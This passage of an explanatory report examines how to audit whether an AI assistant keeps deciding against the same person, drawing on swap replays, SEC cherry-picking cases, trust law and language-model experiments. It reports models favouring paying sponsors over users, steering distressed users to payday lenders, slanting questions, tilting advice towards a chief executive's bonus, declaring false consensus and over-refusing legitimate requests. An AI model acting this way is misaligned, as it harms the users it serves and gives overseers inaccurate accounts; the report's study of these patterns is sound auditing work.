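Adjusting for too little is also a mistake, because an auditor who left out a legitimate policy about client work would blame the assistant for following instructions.

### Swap replay

A stratified comparison shows which losses lack an explanation, but not why the assistant chose Carla. Swap replay tests one possible cause directly by giving the assistant the same decision with two people's identities exchanged. For clash 11, in which Carla had to repair the invoicing tool on a Friday afternoon, the auditor would proceed as follows:

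1. Restore the assistant as it was before the decision, with the same model version, settings, instructions, messages, calendars and stored notes. Use a test copy that can't move anyone's real meetings.
2. Run the original decision many times, since a language model may answer the same question differently. If Carla rarely gets the repair, the restored copy may be incomplete, or her loss may have been a fluke.
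3. Exchange Carla's and Ben's names everywhere, including in the stored notes. Ben is now the person who wrote the tool and would finish soonest. Leave all other facts and wording unchanged.
4. Run the swapped decision equally often and compare the results.
5. Repeat the procedure with Carla and Ana, and with the names listed in different orders.

The results of 100 runs of each version might look like this:

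| Who gets the repair | Carla wrote the tool | Ben wrote the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90 | 30 |
| Ben | 5 | 60 |
| Ana | 5 | 10 |

Both the facts and the names affect who gets the repair. If only the facts mattered, Ben would get it about 90 times in the second column, and if only the names mattered, Carla would still get it about 90 times. The tool's author is 30 percentage points more likely to get the repair if the author is Carla, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

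The number of runs depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. If the person in Carla's position loses with probability p in the original version and q in the swapped one, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For probabilities on either side of one half, this gives:

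| Gap | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 21 |
| 20 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

An auditor who runs clash 11 more times learns more about that clash only. If the auditor can do 400 runs of each version, replaying all 40 clashes ten times each would be a better way to find out why Carla keeps losing.

Researchers use the same logic in counterfactual audits of language models, which change one feature of a case and keep the rest. Bone and colleagues did this with age in a hiring study and found that the models excluded older applicants more often than younger ones with the same profile. They ran each comparison 20 times, which is too few to measure a small bias in a single pair, since the result could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The pattern appears only across many pairs. This pattern is good evidence that age affects the models'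 choices, but it can't establish that any particular applicant lost a job because of age.

### What swap replay misses

An assistant can pass every swap replay and still leave the same person losing every time. In clash 3 it followed the majority, so if Carla and Ben swap places, Ben is outvoted and loses. The assistant treats both names alike, but in the actual disputes Carla keeps ending up in the minority. Passing the replays therefore rules out favouritism towards a name, and the auditor should next examine the decision rule and the facts it relies on.

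Those facts may also be unfair. If the assistant chooses whoever repairs the tool fastest, the replay will show that the assistant assigns repairs by speed, but not that earlier assignments created the difference in speed. Yang and colleagues also suspect that models favour assertive requests. A replay that exchanges only names can't detect this bias, because the wording of each request stays the same. To test for it, the auditor has to keep the names in place and exchange the tone.

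List order can mislead the auditor. Suppose Carla is last on the list and the assistant always decides ties against the last person. If the auditor swaps Ben's and Carla's names without moving their entries, Ben is now last and loses, so the loss seems to follow the facts. If the software then re-sorts the list alphabetically, Carla is last again and loses, so the loss seems to follow her name. The auditor can identify list order as the cause only by changing it separately from the names and facts.

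Swapping Carla's and Ben's names also changes the apparent sex of the person who wrote the tool, so a gap could mean that the assistant has learned something about Carla or that it treats women differently. Replaying the clash with other women's and men's names can help separate these explanations, provided the stored notes stay the same.

Replaying clashes separately also misses effects that build up from one to the next. The auditor could instead swap Carla and Ben before the first clash and let the assistant work through all 40, updating its notes as it goes. This could show whether an early loss leads to later ones, but the auditor would have to guess how the colleagues would have reacted to decisions that never happened.

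## How auditors find this pattern in human institutions

Auditors looking for a party that keeps losing out in human institutions have to work from records. They can't rerun a decision by a fund manager, trustee or judge with the names swapped, as they can with an AI system.

### Trades assigned after the result is known

An investment adviser with many clients often trades for all of them at once. The adviser places a large order through a shared account, called an omnibus or block account, and decides afterwards which client gets which trade. This is legal, but an adviser who waits until prices have moved can give the gains to favoured accounts and the losses to the rest, which is called cherry-picking. A single allocation is weak evidence of cherry-picking because every client has some bad trades, and clients can't see one another's accounts to compare.

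The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, builds such cases in roughly four steps:

1. Collect the adviser's trades, with the time of each trade and of its allocation.
2. Calculate each trade's first-day return, the change in value between the trade and the end of that day.
3. Compare these returns between accounts the adviser had reason to favour and the others.
4. Estimate how often allocations that ignored first-day returns would produce so large a gap.

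The first-day return is useful because the adviser could see it before choosing which account got each trade. Suppose half of 200 trades gain value on the first day, and one account receives 100 trades. If the adviser allocated them without knowing their returns, that account would get about 50 of the gainers, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 65 would be hard to attribute to chance.

In 2015 the SEC announced its first case from a systematic search of advisers' allocation data. The agency accused Mark Welhouse, an adviser in Wisconsin, of keeping options trades that rose during the day and giving clients ones that fell. Regulators had pursued cherry-picking cases like this before, but the newer cases differed in their use of statistics, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017).

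One of these cases involved a victim much like Carla. Judge Higginson (2022) reviewed it for a federal appeals court in *Securities and Exchange Commission versus World Tree Financial, L.L.C*. World Tree was a small Louisiana firm with about 160 clients. Its co-owner placed most trades during the day, but 90 percent of the time he allocated them after the markets had closed. The losing accounts belonged to one client and that client's business. The SEC's expert compared them with the owners' accounts and everyone else's over three years, and calculated that if the allocations had ignored first-day returns, the chance of such patterns would be one in a million. Even if an investigator had picked the unluckiest of the 160 clients, correcting for that choice would only raise the chance to about one in 6,000.

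The expert admitted she could not identify which individual trades were improper. The defence's expert objected that different clients shouldn't be expected to earn identical returns, and that a first-day profit on an unsold stock is not a real gain. The trial judge thought these points explained some of the results but not the overall pattern. The firm's manual had made the co-owner responsible for checking that no account was "systematically disadvantaged by the allocation", yet the firm told its broker that it had kept no allocation records. The court ordered the firm and its co-owner to give up about $348,000 in gains, plus interest and penalties, and the appeals court upheld the judgment.

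### The charges against Ken Leech

A much larger case had a less clear ending. Ken Leech was co-chief investment officer of Western Asset, a California bond manager. In its *Complaint* (2024), the SEC accused him of cherry-picking from January 2021 to October 2023. Leech started trading at about 5 a.m., mostly by phoning brokers. At around 1 p.m., after the exchange had set the day's prices, he usually made a single call to tell his assistant who should get the trades.

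According to the SEC, Leech favoured Macro Opportunities, a strategy he had founded, over two larger ones, Core and Core Plus. A dollar invested in Macro Opportunities could earn the firm about four times as much in fees, and Leech generally received about half of the firm's profits as a bonus. On 4 November 2021, for example, he sold the same Treasury futures at several prices. The sale at $161.50 made about $85,000 on the first day and went to the favoured portfolios. He split a sale at $161.25 between the favoured and disfavoured portfolios. The sale at $160.25 lost about $357,000 and went to the disfavoured portfolios.

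Over 34 months, the favoured portfolios received more than $600 million in net first-day gains, and the others received more than $600 million in net first-day losses. The favoured portfolios gained and the others lost in every month. The SEC put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a trillion. If each month were a fair coin toss, the monthly pattern alone would have a probability of one in 17 billion.

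Such numbers rule out luck, but they can't distinguish cherry-picking from a legitimate difference between the portfolios. The SEC's evidence on that question came from comparing Leech's trades with one another:

- One broker, which handled about 35 percent of his trading, assigned his trades to Macro Opportunities by default. Those trades showed no bias towards first-day gains.
- In October 2023 Western Asset stopped him from trading for the disfavoured portfolios, which left him nothing to choose between. The favoured portfolios' first-day results then fell to roughly break-even.
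- On many days he gave some trades in an instrument to one side and split others in the same instrument evenly, so the instrument apparently suited both.

The first two comparisons are especially informative because they keep the trader and the favoured strategy the same and remove only the chance to choose late.

The clients would have had trouble noticing the loss. In mid-2021 Macro Opportunities held about $13 billion, and Core and Core Plus together held $166 billion. $600 million is 4.6 percent of the Macro Opportunities total but only 0.4 percent of the Core and Core Plus total. Spread over almost three years, a 0.4 percent loss is easy to miss among the ordinary movements of the bond market.

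### How the case ended

Leech denied the accusations. His lawyer argued that they ignored basic differences between bond strategies and that first-day results were irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leech shunted 600 million to favored portfolios, US claims* (2024). Most of the gains and losses were indeed on positions that stayed open, so a trade that lost money on its first day could still make a profit later. The SEC answered that a portfolio that starts ahead is more likely to finish ahead.

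Morningstar's *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the parallel criminal case planned to have professors of finance and statistics testify that only deliberate cherry-picking could explain the pattern. The defence replied that the government had no witness or document showing how the alleged scheme worked. Leech traded by phone, so there was no electronic trail, which made it equally hard to prove his guilt or show his innocence. Morningstar, a company that rates funds, also found the alleged financial motive unconvincing.

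A jury never weighed the statistics because Leech pleaded guilty in June 2026, days before the trial, to obstructing the SEC's investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charges. Prosecutors had accused him of lying when he testified that he had "an allocation in mind" as he placed his trades, according to *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty* (Stempel, 2026). His lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (2026) called the agreement favourable, with a recommended sentence of six to twelve months instead of a possible 65 years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York still described the allocations as fraudulent in *Former Chief Investment Officer Pleads Guilty*.

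Western Asset agreed to pay $100 million for failing to supervise Leech. In October the SEC (2026) asked a court to approve a $3 million penalty against him while he was still awaiting his criminal sentence. Neither he nor the firm admitted the SEC's allegations. The one-in-a-million figure helped win a judgment against World Tree, but no court has ruled on the far more extreme figure in Leech's case.

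An unusual pattern can also mislead regulators. SEC Actions' *The SEC, Enforcement and Statistics* describes a case against Yorkville Advisors that began partly with a statistical screen of fund performance. In 2018 a judge rejected nearly all of the SEC's claims that the firm had misvalued its assets.

### Trustees with several beneficiaries

A trustee manages property for other people, whose interests often conflict. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to act impartially, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". According to the official comment, the trustee must treat beneficiaries equitably in light of the trust's purposes and terms, but not necessarily equally. If a father leaves money mainly to support a disabled daughter, a trustee can spend five times as much on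 her as on her brother and still be impartial, but it would not be impartial to neglect the brother because he complains a lot.

A common conflict arises when one person receives a trust's income for life and others inherit the capital. Suppose a widow receives the income from a $100,000 trust, her children will inherit the capital, and the trustee can choose between two portfolios that each return 5 percent a year.

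| Over 20 years | 5% income, no growth | 2% income, 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total income for the widow | $100,000 | $53,700 |
| Capital left for the children | $100,000 | $180,600 |

With inflation at 2 percent, the $100,000 in the first column would buy only what $67,300 bought at the start. A trustee who kept the first portfolio would make a defensible choice every year, and the children would lose a little each time. Whether that is a breach depends on the terms of the trust and on what the widow needs.

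A beneficiary who waits for the final result may be too late to prove a loss. In 1986 Edith Nestle became entitled to an English family trust that a bank had managed since 1922. The trust had grown from about £50,000 to £269,000, and she argued that proper management would have produced more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal found in 1992 that the bank had misunderstood its investment powers and failed to review the investments regularly. She still lost, because she couldn't show that a competent trustee would have left her better off. The trial judge had also refused to treat the duty of fairness as a mechanical rule, reasoning that trustees should be free to help a widow in hardship even at some cost to a young and wealthy heir.

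Courts expect a trustee to be able to account for everything received, paid out and still held. The Uniform Trust Code requires adequate records and, usually, a report at least once a year to the people who receive or could receive distributions. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, adds that a court may resolve doubts against a trustee who failed to keep proper records, which gives trustees a good reason to keep them. In a criminal trial, where the government must prove guilt, a missing record can help the defendant instead.

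Accounts show who received what, but not necessarily why. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the English Court of Appeal held that trustees generally need not give beneficiaries their reasons for discretionary decisions. A beneficiary can therefore have a complete record of losses but no way to test the explanation for them.

### Disparities that build up across stages

When losses pass from one institution to another, no single set of accounts contains them all. The US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) discusses this problem in a chapter on cumulative disadvantage. Discrimination can accumulate across generations, across stages within one area of life, or from one area to another, as when poor schooling limits someone's choice of jobs. The council therefore recommended more use of longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time.

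Criminal justice suits this kind of audit because a case passes from the police to a prosecutor and then to a judge. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, linked US federal records from arrest to sentencing. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 percent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Most of this gap came from prosecutors' initial choice of charges, especially charges with a mandatory minimum sentence. The odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high for Black arrestees as for comparable white arrestees. If 10 percent of white arrestees faced one, about 16 percent of Black arrestees would.

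A study that compared only people convicted of the same offence would miss most of this, because it would adjust for the prosecutor's choice. Starting from the arrest avoids that mistake, but it doesn't remove any bias in whom the police arrest and for what. Another limitation is that the researchers could adjust only for differences that appear in the files.

A group can fare worse at some stages of a process and better at others. Kutateladze and colleagues (2014), in *Cumulative Disadvantage*, followed 185,275 cases handled by the Manhattan district attorney's office. Black and Latino defendants were more likely than white defendants to be detained before trial, to receive a plea offer that included incarceration, and to be incarcerated. They were also more likely to have their cases dismissed. The dismissals could reflect lenient prosecutors, or they could mean that the police had arrested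 more Black and Latino people on weak evidence. In the second case, counting each dismissal as a favourable decision would record an unjustified arrest as a benefit.

These studies compare groups rather than individuals, but their method also suits an assistant that works in stages. If one component estimates how long each colleague needs for a task and another assigns the work, an auditor should start with the estimates, since the assignments may follow logically from them.

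### Permits that count the existing burden

A neighbourhood can also lose repeatedly, because a regulator that checks only whether each new plant meets its own emission limits can approve one plant after another in the same district. A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to consider the burden a neighbourhood already carries when they make these decisions, and detailed rules followed in 2023.

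The law applies to *overburdened communities*. These are census block groups, areas with usually a few thousand residents at most, that meet at least one of three conditions:

- At least 35 percent of households have a low income.
- At least 40 percent of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribe.
- At least 40 percent of households have limited English.

A company that wants to build certain kinds of facility there, such as an incinerator, a landfill or a large power plant, must assess the likely effects and hold a public hearing. The state's environmental agency looks at 26 stressors, including air pollution, truck traffic, lack of tree cover and unemployment. It counts how many are worse than the median for areas that are not overburdened, using the county or state median, whichever protects residents more. It then compares this count with the typical count in those areas.

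Suppose a community is above the median on 18 stressors and the typical count is 13. If a proposed incinerator can't avoid adding to the burden, the agency must refuse the permit unless the incinerator serves a compelling public interest in that community. This holds even if the same incinerator would be acceptable elsewhere. If an existing facility wants to expand or renew a major permit, the agency can impose conditions but can't refuse on these grounds.

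Unlike a cherry-picking case, this procedure requires no proof that anyone intended harm and no estimate of what chance would produce. The total is enough to change the next decision. The score is crude, though, because a stressor just above the median counts as much as one far above it. The record is also kept by place rather than by person, so if a family moves away after 20 years, the new area's count won't include their past exposure.

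### What makes the pattern detectable

Whether an auditor can find a persistent loser depends on four features of the record.

The World Tree client who lost out kept the same accounts for years, so the SEC's expert could add up that client's results. Nobody can total Carla's losses if an assistant's log identifies people only by their role in each decision, such as "the person asked to move".

Auditors can look for a time-stamped record made before the outcome was known. Western Asset's software let managers enter an allocation before trading, and most of them did so or allocated soon afterwards. Its compliance chief warned staff in 2022 that if someone traded at 8 a.m. and allocated at noon, the firm would struggle to prove that the price movement hadn't influenced the allocation. A record made when Leech traded would have settled most of the argument about what he intended. An AI assistant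 could similarly save the options, the stated preferences and any priority rule before it decides whose interests to sacrifice, since an explanation written afterwards can be made to fit any result.

**Auditors need a comparable outcome measure.** Dollars are easier to compare than early calls and lost holidays, but even in Leech's case the two sides disagreed about whether first-day dollars meant anything. An office should expect the same dispute, which is another reason to agree on the scoring in advance.

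World Tree's client complained about poor results but could not see that other accounts were doing better. Charles Schwab, the broker that held all the accounts, could see this, and its surveillance team noticed the pattern in 2015. Carla, too, may know only that she has had a bad few months. Someone who can read the whole log and gains nothing from the assistant's decisions has to make the comparison for her.

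## What experiments show about language models

Experiments show fairly clearly that language models favour some parties over others, and that the favoured party depends on the model and the task. They show much less about whether the same party keeps losing over a series of decisions, because most present each decision without any history of earlier ones.

### Sharing out work over a hundred rounds

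Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, came closest to a long run of decisions. They had 20 language models hand out work to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of differing ability. Each round went as follows:

1. The model under test received a maths problem or a factual question and chose a recipient, whom it knew only by a code such as AAA.
2. The recipient tried to answer. If it failed, the model could pass the task to another recipient, up to a fixed number of attempts.
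3. The model learned the result, along with running figures for efficiency (correct answers divided by the cost of producing them) and fairness.

Each run had 50 tasks and took about 100 rounds. The researchers treated each task as a benefit, like a paid job. They grouped the tasks so that the same recipients were the strongest throughout a run, which gave the model a reason to keep choosing them.

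The fairness score was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the recipients' task totals. If some of the 12 recipients split all the work equally and the others get none, the score equals the fraction of recipients who get work. A score of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as six recipients splitting all the work equally. The last column of the table converts the scores in this way.

| Who allocated the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | As unequal as sharing among |
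|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 11.5 of 12 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 9.8 of 12 |
| Kimi K2 (the fairest model) | 0.64 | 47.6 | 7.6 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 6.3 of 12 |
| GPT-5 (the least fair model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 5 of 12 |
| A rule that picks from the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 3 of 12 |

All 20 models were less fair than random choice. Drawing lots for 100 tasks among 12 recipients gives an expected fairness of about 0.82 rather than 1, because some recipients are luckier than others. The models' lower scores mean that some recipients got less than their share over a whole run, as in Carla's record.

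Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default, meaning they accept severe inequality to raise total output. The figures only partly support this. GPT-5 was less than half as fair as the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks, but only 14 percent more efficient. Grok 4 was both less fair and less efficient than that rule. A model that strongly prioritized output should have come much closer to 122 on efficiency.

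This is partly because each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability. The models that rank highest as chatbots tended to follow these ratings even when the results favored other recipients. Some recipients therefore probably missed out because of their reputation, with little gain in output.

Missing history may also have contributed. The researchers showed each model only the three latest rounds, to keep the prompts short. The prompts showed the overall fairness figure falling, but probably not which recipients had gone 30 rounds without a task. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a preference for strong recipients from a lack of information about the others.

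The wording of the instructions also affected fairness. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested. None of the ten was as fair as random choice under any of the four kinds of persuasion.

The 20 models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the scores don't describe current assistants. In the simulation, work is a benefit, so the weak recipients lose out. When office work is a burden, such as repairing the invoicing tool on a Friday, the same habit of choosing the strongest candidate means that Carla loses out instead.

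### Which stakeholders come first by default

A model can also favour certain kinds of stakeholder before it knows anything about their record. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and respect chosen values. Each version ranked five company stakeholders 50 times in each of eight business dilemmas. In the cost-cutting dilemma, for example, shareholders wanted better margins, employees wanted no layoffs and customers wanted the same quality of service.

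| | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Average rank of employees, communities and sustainability together | 3.43 | 3.37 |
| Overall imbalance | 0.316 | 0.300 |

To measure imbalance, Park gave 5 points for first place down to 1 for last, and divided by 15 so that each ranking's points add up to 1. The imbalance is the total distance of the five average weights from an equal share of 0.2:

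I = |w₁ − 0.2| + |w₂ − 0.2| + … + |w₅ − 0.2|.

A model that gave the same order every time would score 0.4, the maximum. Alignment training lowered Llama's score from 79 percent of that maximum to 75 percent, so the model still ranked the stakeholders almost as unequally as before, although a different one came first. Customers gained nearly everything that shareholders lost, and the other three stakeholders taken together stayed where they were.

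If a company let such a model settle many trade-offs, the default order could produce a permanent loser, as any other memoryless rule could. Park's experiment doesn't show this directly, because each ranking was a separate answer about an invented company. It also covers only one pair of small models.

How easily an operator can change a default matters as much as the default itself. In a second study, Park gave four models 20 dilemmas, each with one option that better fit the values developers train for, such as safety or honesty, and one that served a business goal. A typical dilemma was whether to halt food production when contamination was rising but still within legal limits. Park then added pressure to choose the business option, such as looming bankruptcy, and counted how often models that had favoured the other option switched.

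| Model | Switches under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 after alignment training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

This firmness is often welcome, since few people want an assistant that sells contaminated food when money is short. But it also means that an employer who disagrees with a model's priorities may be unable to change them with a prompt. However, GPT-5 mini was less firm in protecting stakeholders who are not principals. It switched in seven of the nine cases where the party at risk was someone outside the organisation, compared with none of the 24 cases about physical safety and honesty.

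The direction of a default may also depend on the task. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), researchers had language models negotiate with each other and told one of them to follow an ethical theory. The outcomes did not reliably score best by that theory's measure. They leaned towards prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worst-off count for more. This is nearly the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found.

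### Obeying a ranking of users

An employer can replace the model's default with an explicit ranking, but the model then has to apply it correctly. Yang and colleagues tested this with 26 models in their benchmark Muses-Bench. Each simulated user had an authority level from 1 to 10, and several users' requests arrived together. The model had to decide which requests to accept and then carry them out. For instance, if a chief executive ordered a project stopped and an engineer asked to continue it, the correct response was to follow the chief executive.

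Nearly all the models made more mistakes when the requests conflicted:

| Model | Correctly carried out when users agree | When users conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

Newer models were not always better at choosing whose request to accept. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests, GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 57.1.

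These scores measure how well an assistant obeys a fixed hierarchy. If Carla had the lowest authority level in all 40 clashes, an assistant with a perfect score would decide against her every time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test compliance with explicit policies and leave weighing preferences to future work. They add that the hierarchy is a benchmark setting, not a recommendation for real offices.

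A model's mistakes could reveal more about which users persistently lose than its correct answers do. If GPT-5.6 Sol errs in 13 percent of conflicts, the errors do little lasting harm when they are spread evenly across users, but when they usually favour the most assertive user, others will keep losing out. The published averages don't show which is happening, but a researcher could find out by sorting the errors by the user whose request the model wrongly refused.

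Another part of the benchmark tests whether a model keeps protecting confidential information, such as salaries, while unauthorised users try to obtain it over ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 protected the information 99.7 percent of the time in the first round and 91.1 percent in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 percent by round five and then stayed there. A model that applies a rule correctly once may stop doing so under repeated pressure. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the same happens in disputes over meeting times, but if it does, a colleague who asks five times will get their preferred time over one who asks once.

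Their scheduling task looks most like the work of Carla's assistant, because everyone who has to attend counts equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in only 80 percent of cases. Some failures came from assuming that people were free without asking them, and Llama 3 70B sometimes declared a consensus after a participant had said the time was impossible. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85 percent of cases when participants disclosed their full availability, and in 75 percent when they disclosed only part of it, so people who say little are more likely to end up with a time they can't make. A correct answer in this task suits every required participant, so the task doesn't test how a model decides whom to disadvantage when no option suits everyone.

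In other tests, the agent is supposed to favor one party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) measures whether an agent stays loyal to its one principal while the other party pushes back. The 13 models fell into two groups, one of which refused far too many legitimate requests. The remedies the researchers tried reduced leaks to the other party but also led to more unnecessary refusals.

### The operator against the user

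When a business uses an assistant to serve its customers, every conflict is between the business and a customer. No third party can bear some of the losses, so even a moderate bias towards the business adds up against a regular customer.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants. The operator's instructions included a mild suggestion to favour sponsoring airlines. The user could choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

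Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI, running 100 trials on each. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message:

| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
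| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The study is named after the neutral table, but the table probably accounts for only part of the effect. The most effective addition asked for the table and also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone brought the rate for open models down to 2.4 percent. No version asked for a table and left the choice to the model.

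Either way, one sentence from the user was enough to overcome the bias, so the models were able to serve the user. The operator's instruction to act only in the customer's interest had less effect, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent, whereas the user's request for a table and the cheapest flight lowered it to zero. But users who don't know about the sponsorship have no reason to make that request, so the bias will continue to work against them.

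Maier and colleagues ran 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5, varying the user's wealth and the site's commission. The model recommended the overpriced sponsored flight to users with $500 in 10 to 15 percent of trials and to users with $200,000 in about 90 percent. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent made almost no difference. If these rates held over 40 trips, the wealthy user would get the overpriced flight about 36 times and the poor user about five times.

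Poor users got no such protection when the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. When users described financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand for warnings miscounted as promotion and estimated the error rate at below 2 percent, though 30 replies are too few to rule out a somewhat higher rate.

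The replication also shows that a loss record kept by a language model can depend on which model is used and how it is set up. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same replies to the flight question. GPT-4o classified 47 percent as recommending the sponsored flight, GPT-OSS-120B 65 percent and GPT-4o mini 71 percent. An early version of their program produced a figure of 4.7 percent because the judge used up its word limit on reasoning before it gave an answer. An operator who changed the judge halfway through a record could easily mistake the resulting shift in the figures for a new bias.

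A business can influence a recommendation through the questions a customer is asked beforehand. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used one assistant to question the customer and another to recommend a product, and told only the first about the sponsor. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound and the sponsored pair is more comfortable. If the first assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, a customer who cares mostly about sound may truthfully answer "comfort" and be recommended the sponsored pair.

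In Li's test of 40 simulated purchases, a mild hint about the sponsor changed no choices. An explicit order to ask slanted questions raised the share of sponsored products from 40 to 70 percent and left the customer worse off in 12 cases. No record of stated preferences would contain this loss. Another model judged 20 of the slanted recommendations and found all of them consistent with the customer's answers, although five were clearly poor choices for that customer. The test was small, and its products and customers were artificial, so it doesn't show that real shops do this.

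### Favouring the person in charge

In a workplace, the party that an AI assistant consistently favors may be its own supervisor. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models for this bias over 5,757 trials. The models advised an invented company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. Cutting would raise this year's profit but reduce later growth. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profit reached $9.8 million.

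The researchers varied whether the company was going to reach the target anyway or miss it by $30,000, in which case a cut could save the bonus. They also varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They instructed the model to be objective in every version.

| The model reports to | Increase in the recommended cut when the bonus is at risk |
|---|---|
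| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 points |
| The auditor | 4.3 points |

Some increase might be reasonable whoever the model reports to, since a company has its own reasons to care about a profit target. The evidence for loyalty is therefore the difference between two rows:

8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 percentage points.

The difference is just under $3,000 on a research budget of $75,000, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 6.5 percent of the time in a test for bias towards the chief executive only, and 12.9 percent of the time in a test for bias in either direction. The bonus made no detectable difference in a control case involving an equipment purchase that would not affect this year's profit.

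A follow-up with four models works much like a swap replay and gives stronger evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the chief executive received the bonus and by 4.2 when the other executive did, and all four models showed a gap in the same direction. However, the cut also rose by 13.6 points in a third version, where nobody received a bonus and the company only had to meet the profit forecast it had given shareholders. Models may therefore take any target seriously if it seems to belong to someone they serve. So and Imas caution that this version is harder to compare with the others, because it changes the goal as well as the beneficiary.

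Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Telling the models to consider the interests of all stakeholders made no measurable difference. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and should not be a reason for cuts reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. An employer who wants an even-handed assistant should probably name the specific interest it must ignore, since a general appeal to fairness may have no effect.

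A bias of this size would be very hard to find in one team's record. If the assistant's loyalty to Ana, as team leader, raised Carla's chance of losing a clash from 33 to 40 percent, Carla would lose about three more of every 40 clashes. The betting test would need more than 400 clashes on average to detect the difference. Experiments can find biases this small because they repeat one decision thousands of times.

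### The missing experiment

None of these experiments follows the same principals through a long series of conflicts:

| Experiment | Who can lose | Decisions in a row | What the model sees of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Other models that receive tasks | About 100 | The three latest rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | Users with fixed ranks | Up to 10 rounds of one conversation | The conversation |
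| Park | Groups such as employees | 1 | Nothing |
| Maier and colleagues | The user | 1 | Nothing |
| So and Imas | The company | 1 | Nothing |

No experiment found by December 2026 fills this gap. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026), Lee, Bu and colleagues still relied on the benchmark by Shi and colleagues as evidence of how models share resources over long periods. They warn that patterns of marginalisation may go unnoticed unless someone studies conflicts among many agents over time.

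Two related experiments suggest that a model could behave differently over a series of decisions than in single ones. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models delegated 50 tasks in a row, each to one of two other agents, one of which was better. In most runs the model settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and sometimes that agent was the worse one. If assistants assign chores in the same way, whoever gets the first few could keep getting them, much as in the Pólya urn.

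*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied decisions made in pairs. The models moved towards their partner's position about as much as people do, but showed little of the give and take in which each side responds to the other's last concession. An average over all rounds hid this difference. The models' statements about who was responsible for a decision also had little to do with how far they compromised, so asking an assistant whether it has been fair to Carla would be a poor substitute for counting how often it sacrificed her interests.

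The missing experiment would not be hard to build:

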